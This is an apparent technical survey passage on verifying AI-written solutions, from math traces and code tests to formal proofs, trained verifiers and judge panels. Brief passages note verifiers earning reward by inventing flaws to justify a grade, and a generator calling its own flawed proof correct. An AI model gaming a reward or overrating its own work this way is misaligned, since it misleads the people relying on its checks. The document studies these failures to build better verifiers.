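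On the 1,319 test questions, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.741. At its working threshold, it flagged 540 traces, of which 473 were wrong, a precision of 87.6%. But 72.2% of all first attempts were wrong, so a flag multiplied the odds of an error by only 2.7.

The detector did worst on traces that carry out a wrong plan correctly. It flagged these less often (12%) than it flagged correct traces (18.3%). It flagged 28% of the traces that misread the question and then correctly solved the wrong problem. Together these two types made up 47.5% of the failures in the training data.

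One test question concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. It had no reason to multiply the eggs by three, but all four equations are true, the trace uses every number in the question, and the result is an amount of money. The detector gave the trace a 0.581 chance of being wrong, below the threshold of 0.683, so it did not flag the trace.

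LLaMA-2-7B-chat solved only 27.8% of the questions at the first attempt, which is weak by current standards, so the share of errors with sound arithmetic may differ in newer models. It could well be higher, since stronger models probably make fewer simple arithmetic mistakes. The detector should miss these errors in any model, because a badly chosen calculation produces no false equation if the model carries it out correctly. Hegde presents this as a limit of the signals the detector extracts, and does not claim that nothing in a trace could reveal such errors. For example, a reader who understands the egg question can see that the first step is wrong.

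### Testing the method on an altered problem

Hegde's second verifier gets new evidence by changing the problem. Software testers call this metamorphic testing and use it when they don't know the right output for an input but do know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare.

The first step turns the trace into a program. A parser replaces each number that appears in the question with a variable, and each result of an earlier step with a link to that step. The egg trace becomes

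income = price × (eggs × eaten − eaten − baked).

The second step changes one quantity in the question, for example the price from $2 to $5. The program then gives 5 × 41 = 205, the answer that the trace's method implies for the changed question. The model also answers the changed question from scratch. If its answer matches the program's result, the test supports the trace. Otherwise, the test refutes the trace. Hegde ran two such tests on the egg trace, and both refuted it.

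| Question | Program's result | Model's answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 82 | 18 |
| Price of $5 instead of $2 | 205 | 450 | 45 |
| 32 eggs instead of 16 | 178 | 72 | 50 |

The test does not use the true answers, but they show that the model got both changed questions wrong. The refutations therefore reflect the model's unreliability as well as the faulty trace.

A change has to meet five conditions. The number being changed must occur exactly once in the question, the trace (or another candidate for the same question) must use it, the new value must not already appear in the question, the question must still make sense, and the program's result must change. The third condition would matter in the pen problem, because with 8 boxes instead of 12, the programs from both traces would give (8 − 3) × 8 × 2 = 80, and the test could not distinguish them.

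Hegde found a valid change for 937 of the 1,319 questions, or 71.0%. For 847 of these, the first trace also ended in a readable answer, and 31.6% of those traces were correct. The test supported 241 of the traces, of which 60.6% were correct, and refuted the other 606, of which 20.1% were correct. A verifier that accepts only supported traces would therefore reject 83.6% of the incorrect traces (its TNR) but accept only 54.5% of the correct ones (its TPR).

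Unlike the static detector, the test worked on every type of error for which it could run.

| Type of trace | Share of wrong traces in training data | Share that the test refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan, sound arithmetic | 23.8% | 78% |
| Misread question, sound arithmetic | 23.7% | 85% |
| Computation error in a good plan | 12.7% | 83% |
| Missing intermediate result | 10.7% | 84% |
| Algebra set up but never solved | 8.8% | 96% |
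| Unclassified | 8.2% | 94% |
| No engagement with the question | 6.8% | no valid test |
| Cut off before the end | 5.2% | 92% |
| Correct | – | 45.5% |

Refutation is weak evidence that a trace is faulty, because the model may instead have answered the changed question incorrectly. LLaMA-2-7B-chat answered only 28.6% of the changed questions correctly. Support is stronger evidence because it requires the two results to match, which rarely happens by accident. It multiplied the odds that a trace was correct by 3.3. Hegde expects a stronger model to refute fewer correct traces but has not tested one.

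Hegde tested only one trace per question, so the test probably succeeds partly by telling easy questions from hard ones. On an easy question, both the trace and the model's answer to the changed version are more likely to be right, so correct traces get more support. Hegde notes this correlation when explaining why support was more common than a simple calculation predicts.

The test cannot detect a misreading that the model repeats on the changed question. In the pen problem, the program from the $144 trace is (boxes − broken) × pens × price. With 20 boxes it gives (20 − 3) × 8 × 2 = 272, while the right answer is (8 − 3) × 20 × 2 = 200. If the model makes the same mistake again, it answers 272, and the test supports the wrong trace. Suppose the model misreads the problem 80% of the time, whatever the number of boxes, and otherwise gets it right. Then the test supports the $144 trace 80%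 of the time and the $120 trace 20% of the time.

In Hegde's data, the test supported 95 of the 579 wrong traces, and it missed wrong plans most often. It could support a larger share of wrong traces from a model whose mistakes are more consistent. A stronger generator might therefore make the test's refutations more reliable but its support less reliable. Despite better detection, none of Hegde's retry policies improved accuracy significantly, since retrying helps only if it corrects more answers than it damages.

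### Running code against tests

For code, a verifier can run the solution. This matters because, as Chi found, easily computed features of a coding trace predicted correctness no better than guessing. But a test suite checks only the inputs and outputs its writer chose.

Suppose a program for the pen problem computes (boxes − broken) × pens × price, the formula behind the $144 answer. In a test with 12 boxes of 8 pens, none broken, at $2 each, the program returns the correct answer, $192. The program passes even though the test runs every line of it. Only a test with some broken pens and unequal numbers of boxes and pens per box would expose the error.

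In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) distinguish two weaknesses of this kind: coverage gaps, where the tests never run some of the code, and semantic blind spots, where the tests run the code but don't check the behaviour that is wrong, as in the pen program. In one of their examples, from the website framework Django, the task was to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so twenty-five proposed fixes passed even though they would fail if the password were stored as a number.

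Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches that the thirty top-ranked coding agents had submitted to SWE-bench Verified and that had passed its tests. They strengthened the tests in two stages. First, a language model wrote tests for code that each patch affected but the existing tests did not run. Then a model wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the tests, and wrote new tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the collected patches (19.78%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

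The thirty agents attempted 500 issues each, so the original tests had already rejected 3,959 of 15,000 attempts. If all of those were wrong, and the stronger tests are right about the other 2,184, the original tests rejected 3,959 of 6,143 wrong attempts, which gives a rough TNR estimate of 0.64. Their precision was about 80% because the agents solved most of the issues. With the same error rates and a pass rate of 0.2, precision would be only 41%, although errors by weaker agents may be easier to catch.

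Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review in which 12.75% of 251 patches from one agent were wrong but passed the tests, and a study of three systems in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. The estimates cover different agents, and each depends on how hard the researchers looked for errors. The highest estimate could also be inflated, since the stronger tests may reject some valid patches. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by loosening tests that depended on details of the reference fix, but they used language models both to loosen the tests and to judge which alternative patches were equivalent.

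Their method used the reference fix throughout, so the designer of a gate for new problems cannot copy it directly. The designer can still write some deliberately wrong solutions and check that the test suite rejects them.

Chip designers face the same problem. Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Verify the Verifier*, inserted 564 bugs into four components of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and ran the project's own functional tests. Of these bugs, 241 passed every test. The researchers removed duplicates, changes with no effect on behaviour, bugs that the tests never triggered, and cases that their tools could not handle or decide. They confirmed that 41 of the remaining 68 violated the chip's specification.

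The tests missed these bugs because their checkers skipped the comparisons that would have exposed them. One component produces electrical pulses of a set length and spacing. Its checker silently discards any pulse whose spacing, or period, is not as expected, and compares only the remaining pulses with the expected ones. The tests therefore pass even when a bug changes the period. The checker for another component compares the bytes that component sends and receives but never checks certain timing settings.

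To find the bugs, Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the specification and a record of every signal in the component, including internal ones, during the passing tests. The model did not see the design's source code at this stage. It first described behaviour that seemed to contradict the specification, then wrote assertions, which are conditions the signals must always satisfy. A formal verification tool either proved each assertion for every state the design can reach or produced a counterexample. A bug counted as confirmed if the tool proved an assertion on the original design and the same assertion failed on the altered one. When the model had only the specification and a list of signal names, the same procedure confirmed 11 bugs instead of 41, so most of the detections depended on evidence from running the design.

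The figure of 41 in 564 does not estimate how many real bugs escape testing, because a language model inserted the bugs. The researchers also ran each test with only one random seed, while OpenTitan's usual procedure uses more, so further runs might have caught some of the 41. But the count could also be too low, because some of the 27 unconfirmed candidates may violate the specification.

A good set of tests can still fail because of how the verifier combines their results. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 defects in one test-based verifier, of which 24 rejected right work and two accepted wrong work. One of those two gave full marks for passing at least 90% of cases. Passing 12 of 13 circuit designs was therefore enough, and a submission passed even though one of its designs had a proven counterexample. A percentage tolerance is reasonable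 for small numerical differences, but a counterexample proves an error however many other cases pass.

### Translating a solution into a form that can be checked

Most written solutions have no test suite. A verifier can instead translate them into a form with explicit steps, have a program check as much as possible, and leave the rest to a language model. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small programming language. Each step must list the facts it depends on and belong to one of four types: computing a value, assuming something from the problem, deducing a claim, or stating the conclusion.

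A program checks that steps depend only on facts already available, that each calculation gives the stated result, and that the solution satisfies any constraint the translation expresses as code, such as a robot's position never being (2, 3). A language model judges whether assumptions fit the problem, whether deductions follow, whether the solution meets constraints expressed only in words, and whether the conclusion follows from the earlier claims. If any check fails, the generator receives a description of the error and tries again, up to five times.

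How much the program can check depends on the task. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, it handled 80.7% of the computation checks but only 10.8% of the constraint checks. In robot planning on a grid, it handled 62% to 71% of the computation checks and 36% to 43% of the constraint checks. On stories about family relationships, it handled less than 3% of either kind.

The gains in accuracy partly follow this pattern. With Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking as the generator, VeryTrace raised planning success from 60.3% to 89.3%, while the best rival method reached 70.0%. On the family stories it raised accuracy from 36.0% to 70.0%, but a method that has the model write and answer its own checking questions reached 70.3%. On AIME, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 90.0%, a gain of only two of the 30 problems. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the mechanical checks with a model's judgments, the AIME score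 fell back to 83.3%, and success on the largest planning tasks fell from 82% to 77%. All these results come from using the verifier with repeated attempts at repair, so they do not show how well the verifier works alone.

Zhong and colleagues separately tested VeryTrace on GSM8K solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical reasoning. It accepted 9.7% of the wrong solutions (a TNR of 0.903) and rejected 11.4% of the right ones (a TPR of 0.886). If these error rates stayed the same, its precision would be 97% at a pass rate of 0.8 and 70% at a pass rate of 0.2.

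The $144 trace could pass the mechanical checks, since 12 − 3 equals 9. The check on the conclusion would also miss the error, because it assumes the earlier claims are valid. To catch the error, the translation would have to record the number of unbroken pens per box as a constraint, or write the claim that nine boxes remain as a separate deduction for the model to judge.

#### Making every change explicit

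Theoria is built around claims that enter a solution without justification. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, rewrite a solution as a series of states, each a list of what the solution has established and what it still has to find. Each change from one state to the next needs one of three licences: a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. In symbols, if Δ is the set of changes between two states and L is the set of changes that the stated evidence permits, a step is acceptable only if

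Δ(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ) ⊆ L.

A new state may be true and still fail this condition if the stated evidence does not account for everything that changed. For the pen problem, the first state might include "12 boxes", "8 pens in each box" and "3 pens in every box are broken". The $144 trace would then add "9 boxes to sell" and cite 12 − 3 = 9 as evidence. The calculation supports the number 9 but not the claim that nine boxes remain, and a judge can see this by comparing the two states.

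All the judges in Theoria are language models. Some recompute calculations, some check citations, and one compares the initial state with the problem. They can use tools, but no formal checker confirms their verdicts. Another model decides whether an objection is pedantic, and a repair loop gives the system a limited number of more attempts.

On 185 expert-level questions from a cleaned version of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, Theoria certified 105 answers (57% coverage), of which 96 matched the answer key (91.4% precision). It declined to certify the other 80, 58 of which were correct. The solver alone was right on 83.8% of all questions. However, two language models that gave each solution an overall score reached 92.4% and 93.3% precision when Saldivar and Slivinski accepted each model's 105 highest-scoring answers.

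The detailed format helped more with planted errors. Saldivar and Slivinski put one error into each of 95 proofs and compared Theoria's judges with a single overall judgment, using GPT-5.5 with web search for both.

| Planted error | Proofs | Theoria caught | Overall judgment caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
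| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Almost all the difference comes from hidden premises, as the design would suggest. A false sum is visible in ordinary prose, but a missing assumption is easier to overlook until the format makes it explicit. However, the researchers chose the proportions of error types in this test. On the real questions, where errors occurred naturally, the format did not improve precision.

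Theoria and one of the overall judges made mostly different mistakes. At least one of them accepted a wrong answer on 14 questions, but both did on only two. Accepting an answer when at least two of the three verifiers accepted it gave 93.6% precision at 59% coverage. Saldivar and Slivinski calculated this from results they already had, and the improvement over the better overall judge is too small to show whether the combination is more precise.

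They also set out what no check of this kind can find. The chance of missing an error is

P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(judge misses it, given that it is exposed).

Theoria's format can reduce the first term, and better judges can reduce the last factor. But no verifier that works from the rewritten proof alone can detect an error that changes none of the states and leaves every step with a valid licence. This is close to true by definition, but it helps identify the errors that remain. Saldivar and Slivinski give two examples: an initial state that reads "at most" as "at least", and a term whose meaning shifts gradually over several steps, none of which looks wrong. If the first state for the pen problem said "3 boxes are broken", every later step towards $144 could have a valid licence. Only the judge that compares that state with the original question could catch the error.

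#### Splitting a proof into modules

Long proofs are also hard to check because a judge has to keep track of many definitions and earlier results. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) use a language model to rewrite a proof as a set of modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them in ordinary mathematical language. A model checks one module at a time, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. Another call to the model picks out the serious errors from those reported. The system repeats the procedure several times and accepts the proof only if no run finds an error.

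Here a program checks little more than whether the rewrite has the required format. Language models judge the mathematics and, in most of the experiments, whether the rewrite is faithful to the original. The faithfulness check matters because a model might repair a mistake while rewriting the proof, and the verifier would then approve a better proof than the one it received. The model's instructions forbid such repairs.

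In one of their examples, a proof first shows that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. It later uses this result as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The module displays the earlier result next to the argument that uses it, which makes the mismatch easy to see, and the verifier caught it.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 16 AI-written proofs of research-level problems, in which expert referees had found 24 distinct errors. With GPT-5.5, one run of the method found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its flags were justified. A direct check of the original proofs found 54%, or about three fewer errors, with 76% of flags justified. Only three of the 16 proofs were correct, so the test provides little evidence about how often the method rejects correct proofs.

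A larger test used 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected 109 errors. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the modular method found more of these errors than the direct check and raised fewer flags that matched none of them. Both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs. Some of the unmatched flags may point to real errors that the authors never disclosed.

The rewriting seems to account for part of the gain. On competition proofs from the Hard2Verify benchmark, the modular rewrite still helped when a model judged all of it in one call. Checking each step of the original proof separately took about 56 calls per proof to find as many errors as a single direct check. The last stage also matters, because the method did worse than the direct check when the researchers had that stage accept every reported error.

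#### Full formal proof

In Lean, a proof assistant, every definition and inference has one exact meaning. A small program called the kernel checks the whole proof, so no model has to judge any step. If the kernel works correctly, it accepts no invalid proof, which gives Lean a much stronger guarantee than the other translations.

The difficulty is translating a problem and its solution into Lean. Barkallah and colleagues point out that Lean's libraries lack much of modern research mathematics, and that formalising such work can take experts months or years even with AI assistance. The projects they cite date from 2022 and 2024, so formalisation may be faster today. Neither they nor Saldivar and Slivinski measure how well a Lean-based gate performs. That would require knowing what share of solutions can be translated, which determines coverage, and how often the formal statement matches the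 original question, which limits precision.

### When the formal statement is wrong

The pen problem shows how a valid proof can support a wrong answer. Lean would accept proofs of both (8 − 3) × 12 × 2 = 120 and (12 − 3) × 8 × 2 = 144, because both equations are true. A more detailed formal statement could define boxes, pens and income, but if it subtracted the broken pens from the number of boxes, Lean would still accept a proof that the income is $144. Someone still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the original question.

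A specification can also be wrong before any translation begins. When Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues ran their system on the unmodified chip components, Claude Opus 5.5 reported nine anomalies, all of them real contradictions between OpenTitan's documentation and its design. For example, the documentation for the component that generates signal patterns says that disabling a channel returns its outputs to their inactive levels, but the design keeps the channel active until the pattern is complete. This contradiction produced 31 assertions that failed on the original design. The assertions matched the documentation, and the formal tool correctly found that the design violated them, but these failures were not evidence of the inserted bugs.

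The researchers in that study could discard such assertions because they had the original design for comparison. A team working on a new chip has no version known to be free of bugs, so when an assertion fails, an engineer would have to decide whether the design, the documentation or the assertion is wrong. This could require a lot of reviewing, since 86 of the 167 assertions that reached the formal tool failed on the original design.

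VeryTrace uses one call to a language model to extract the facts, assumptions and constraints from the question alone, and a separate call to translate the solution trace. A model that sees both at once might leave out a constraint that the trace violates. On AIME, separating the two calls solved one more of the 30 problems than combining them. It also raised success on 150 small planning tasks from 88.4% to 94.7%, but lowered accuracy on 150 family stories from 70.7% to 69.3%.

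Extracting the facts separately keeps an error in the trace from influencing the formal statement, but it does not make the two readings of the question independent. If the extracting model also reads "3 pens in every box are broken" as three lost boxes, it will record the wrong facts without seeing the trace, and the $144 solution will satisfy them.

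## Training a verifier to read solutions

VeryTrace and Theoria leave many judgments to general-purpose language models, because no program can check whether nine boxes remain. A designer can also train a model to make these judgments, using solutions labeled right or wrong. The designer hopes the model learns to connect the three broken pens with pens instead of boxes. But training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label, and a solution's length or topic may predict it so well that the verifier never learns to check the steps.

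### Three designs

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained verifiers with labels based only on final answers. A GPT-3 model generated 100 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, and they labelled each solution 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The verifier, another GPT-3 model, reads the problem and the solution and outputs a score after every token. Training minimises the squared difference between these scores and the label, along with the usual next-token loss of a language model. The score after the last token estimates the chance that the solution is correct.

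Every token in a solution has the same target, so even the opening words of the $144 trace have a target of 0, though a correct trace might start the same way. A verifier that scored only at the end of the solution learned faster, but one that scored every token overtook it. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that scoring every token encourages a verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising right answers. With 100 candidates per problem, a generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led the researchers to suspect that their verifiers often relied on coarse heuristics.

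A label for the whole solution does not show where the error is, and a solution that reaches the right answer by luck is labelled correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their process reward model (PRM) reads a solution up to the end of a step and predicts that step's label. Training maximises the log-probability of the human label, and the score for a solution is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct. In the $144 trace, the step 12 − 3 = 9 would get a negative label. If the PRM gives that step 0.1 and the next two 0.9 each, the trace scores about 0.08.

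Multiplying step scores also lowers the scores of long solutions. Three steps at 0.98 each give 0.94, but thirty give 0.55, so with a single threshold for acceptance, long solutions would need higher step scores to pass. Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to rank solutions to the same problem, where this matters less.

On 234 recent exam questions, choosing among 100 solutions with their largest PRM gave 72.9% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for a final-answer verifier and 61.3% for a majority vote. The PRM and the final-answer verifier had different training data, so the researchers also compared step labels with final-answer labels on identical sets of solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels did better at every dataset size.

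Neither design writes anything down before giving a score. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a model to write out a check first. It reads the problem, the solution and an instruction to verify step by step. The training target is a written check followed by "Yes" or "No", and the loss is the ordinary next-token loss on that text, plus a weighted term for generating correct solutions. Because a check can contain mistakes of its own, the verifier writes 32 of them and averages the probability of "Yes":

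score = (1/32) Σ P(Yes | problem, solution, check i).

The researchers gave a language model a correct solution to use when writing the training checks, then kept the checks that reached the right verdict. Filtering by verdict alone can keep checks with bad explanations, because a model that guesses is right half the time. The verifier never sees the correct solution.

One of their examples closely resembles the pen problem. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and pays $10 a month for Netflix. Two other services normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for bundling them. The solution uses $10 as the full price of both services together, so it prices the bundle at $8 and concludes that he saves $42. The bundle costs $16, so he saves $34. A verifier that only outputs a score gave the solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the price of the bundle, found the mismatch and gave it 0.0015.

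In a second example, an algebra slip on a harder problem, the scores were 0.827 and 0.438. The generative verifier's score was correctly below 0.5, but an average of 0.438 means that many of its 32 checks missed the error. Zhang and colleagues chose both examples as illustrations. On the full GSM8K test set, using a generative verifier to choose among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro raised accuracy from 73% to 93.4%.

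### Choosing training solutions that force a verifier to read

A verifier trained on one solution per problem can do well by recognising which problems are hard, without reading the solutions. If each problem instead comes with 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, a score based only on the problem does no better than giving every solution 0.5, so the verifier has to read the solutions to do better.

Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem, which does not guarantee this balance. If 90 of a problem's solutions are right, the verifier is still rewarded for giving all 100 a score of 0.9. Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions overall, but that does not necessarily balance them within each problem.

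The choice of wrong solutions matters too, because a verifier learns little from obvious errors. Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers mostly "convincing" wrong solutions, which the current PRM scored highly even though the final answer was wrong. They tested this selection in a smaller experiment, where 80% of the training solutions were the most convincing wrong ones and the rest were the most convincing of those left over. They estimate that it was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection.

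The drawback is that only 13.2% of the solutions labelled in the main phase reached the right answer. This does limited harm to a PRM, since 74.1% of the individual steps were correct. A final-answer verifier trained on the same solutions, mostly failures, could learn to reject nearly everything, so Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on randomly sampled solutions instead.

### The AdvancedMathBench pipeline

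A proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, which rules out this way of finding convincing errors. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, looked instead for proofs on which a verifier disagrees with itself. Several models wrote proofs for university-level problems, and the model Intern-S2-Preview-35B judged each proof several times. If q is the share of runs that accept a proof, the disagreement is the entropy

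H = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q),

which is zero for a unanimous verdict and highest at q = 0.5. The researchers discarded proofs with clear verdicts and sent the contested ones to experts, which produced about 2,000 annotated proofs for training. This selection has a blind spot. A flawed proof that every run accepts has an entropy of zero, just like an easy correct one, so the experts may never see it.

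The experts read past the first error. One example is an attempted proof that a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. Step 5 mixes up a sign convention, which is easy to fix. Step 9 finds the only curve that satisfies a necessary condition for a minimum and treats it as the minimum, without showing that a minimum exists. This gap invalidates the proof, but the experts would have recorded only the sign error if they had stopped at step 5.

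Most of the contested proofs were flawed, so the researchers repaired flawed proofs to add more correct examples to the training set. The models that had written the proofs revised them using the experts' suggestions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 checked the results. About 1,200 repaired proofs passed and were added. A repaired proof should resemble the original in style and layout, so the error should be the main difference the verifier can learn from. Some repairs may still contain errors that both checking models missed.

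The verifier then learned by reinforcement. It wrote an analysis of each proof, and another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared the analysis with the expert annotation and assigned a reward:

- 1 for correctly accepting a proof, or for rejecting it and finding all the relevant errors;
- 0.75 for finding the decisive error but missing minor ones or adding a few false objections;
- 0.5 for rejecting a flawed proof for mostly wrong reasons;
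- 0 for the wrong verdict.

This scale reduces the incentive to reject blindly. Suppose the verifier can find no error in a proof that has probability q of being flawed. If only the verdict counts, the expected reward is q for rejecting and 1 − q for accepting, so rejecting is better when q exceeds 1/2. With the graded reward, rejecting for an invented reason has an expected reward of only 0.5q, so it is better only when q exceeds 2/3.

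Finally, the trained verifier judges each proof eight times, and the pipeline accepts the proof only if all eight judgments are "correct". Kong and colleagues used 94 held-out proofs to measure the effect of each ingredient. The last column shows TPR/(1 − TNR), the factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct.

| Version | TPR | TNR | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 76.1% | 51.6% | 1.6 |
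| Trained with a reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 2.0 |
| Trained with the graded reward instead | 66.1% | 72.1% | 2.4 |
| With more annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 2.8 |
| With repaired proofs as well | 81.4% | 77.0% | 3.5 |
| Accepting only if all eight passes accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 5.3 |

The extra annotated proofs made the verifier reject more proofs, both correct and incorrect. Adding the repaired proofs brought the true positive rate back up from 56.8% to 81.4% and lowered the true negative rate by less than three points. With the full pipeline, precision would be about 95% at a pass rate of 0.8 and 57% at a pass rate of 0.2.

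Those figures probably overstate how well a gate would do on new problems. The pipeline's prompt can include a reference solution, which such a gate would not have. The training proofs also cover the benchmark's problems, so training may have included the problems behind the 94 test proofs, though not the proofs themselves. With so few test proofs, a difference of five points in either rate may reflect only two or three proofs.

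### A verifier for the verifier

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, also wanted a verifier that rejects proofs for the right reasons. Their verifier grades a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. At first the reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between this grade and an expert's, so a verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right grade and inventing a flaw to justify it.

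They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on expert ratings of the verifier's analyses. It judges whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the grade. The reward for the verifier became

reward = format × grade accuracy × quality of the analysis.

Because the terms multiply, a rejection based on an invented flaw earns nothing if the meta-verifier rates the analysis 0, whereas in AdvancedMathBench it still earns 0.5. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of the grades stayed the same. The quality scores came from the same meta-verifier that the verifier was trained to score well with, so part of the rise may reflect what that meta-verifier tends to rate highly. In AdvancedMathBench, rewarding the reasons also improved the verdicts, raising the TNR by about five points.

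The two second checks see different things. The one in AdvancedMathBench reads the expert's annotation, which makes its task easy (it agreed with human raters 96.7% of the time) but limits it to annotated proofs. The meta-verifier of Shao and colleagues works without an annotation, so it can help to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a flaw m times, and the analysis counts as valid if most assessments confirm it.
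3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest grade are valid, the proof gets that grade. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, it gets 1. Otherwise the researchers discard it or send it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment. Still, if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, proofs containing it get the label 1, and the next verifier learns to accept them. *ScalePRM* (2025) also has a model review written checks for missed errors, false alarms, right labels with wrong explanations, and verdicts that do not follow from the analysis.

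Shao and colleagues also found a reason to keep verification apart from generation. When they prompted a generator to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to label the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They later trained the generator to assess its own work and rewarded it for reporting errors.

### Repeated passes

Suppose a verifier accepts half of all wrong proofs and 95% of valid ones on each pass, and its errors are independent across passes. If it checks each proof eight times, the chance that all eight passes accept is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, for a wrong proof and 0.95⁸, or 66%, for a valid one. Requiring fewer acceptances keeps more of the valid proofs.

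| Rule | Valid proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 95% | 50% |
| All of eight passes | 66% | 0.4% |
| At least seven of eight | 94% | 3.5% |
| At least six of eight | 99% | 14% |

Passes by the same model share many of their errors. If the errors were independent, a designer could allow one dissenting pass and have an excellent verifier. A single pass of the trained AdvancedMathBench verifier accepts 81.4% of valid proofs and 23.0% of wrong ones. With independent errors, the rule of eight, which accepts a proof only if all eight passes accept it, would have accepted only 19% of the valid proofs and almost none of the wrong ones. It actually accepted 79.4% of the valid proofs and 15.0% of the wrong ones.

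The reason is that proofs differ in how likely a pass is to accept them. If a pass accepts a particular proof with probability q, the share of proofs accepted in all k passes is the average of qᵏ over all proofs. As k grows, this average approaches the share of proofs that the verifier always accepts. The measured figures would fit, for example, a verifier that always accepts 15% of the wrong proofs and accepts each of the others about 9% of the time. A single pass would then accept 23% of the wrong proofs, and either eight or a hundred passes would accept 15%, because repetition only removes wrong proofs that the verifier sometimes rejects.

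Shared errors also explain why strict rules can work. In their most compute-intensive search, Shao and colleagues kept refining proofs until one passed all 64 verification attempts. If a valid proof had an independent 95% chance of passing each attempt, it would pass all 64 only 4% of the time. The system still found such proofs for most of the competition problems it attempted, and experts confirmed complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system had many candidates to choose from, but the verifier must also have accepted some proofs almost every time.

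### Panels of different judges

Using several models should make errors less alike, but it helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of nine judges were correlated across 1,000 items. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of k judges is worth about

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18 votes. By the same formula, no number of further judges with the same correlation could bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

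Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, varied the instructions instead of the model. They had noticed that models often accept flawed proofs either by repeating the faulty reasoning and approving it, or by filling a gap with their own argument and giving the proof credit for it. One of their prompts uses the second tendency by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject the proof if the repair is more than trivial.

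With the strictest single prompt, GPT-OSS-120B identified 108 of 140 known errors, while a set of twelve prompts together caught nearly all of them. But some prompts rejected up to 37.3% of valid proofs, so requiring every prompt to accept would have been too strict. The final system makes twelve calls, five with a general prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls do. For the smaller model Qwen3.5-35B on one set of olympiad proofs, the average of the true positive and true negative rates rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs on which three repeated judgments agreed rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

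Adding a different kind of evidence to a panel seems promising too. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge 3,241 programs and replaced one of their votes with the result of running a fifth of the available tests. This didn't measurably change the number of effective votes. It improved accuracy only where the panel had split 4–3, because one vote can't change the majority in a wider split. When the test result replaced a vote on the majority side, overall accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6%.

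The panel had made 569 errors, and in 370 of them at least five judges were wrong, so no single vote could have corrected the verdict. The tests alone were right 87.6% of the time, more often than the panel with or without the tests' vote. The comparison favors the tests, because they came from the same suite that defined which programs were correct and so never rejected a correct one. Even so, it suggests that where good tests exist, they should sometimes overrule a panel instead of counting as one more vote.

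### Which training ingredients matter

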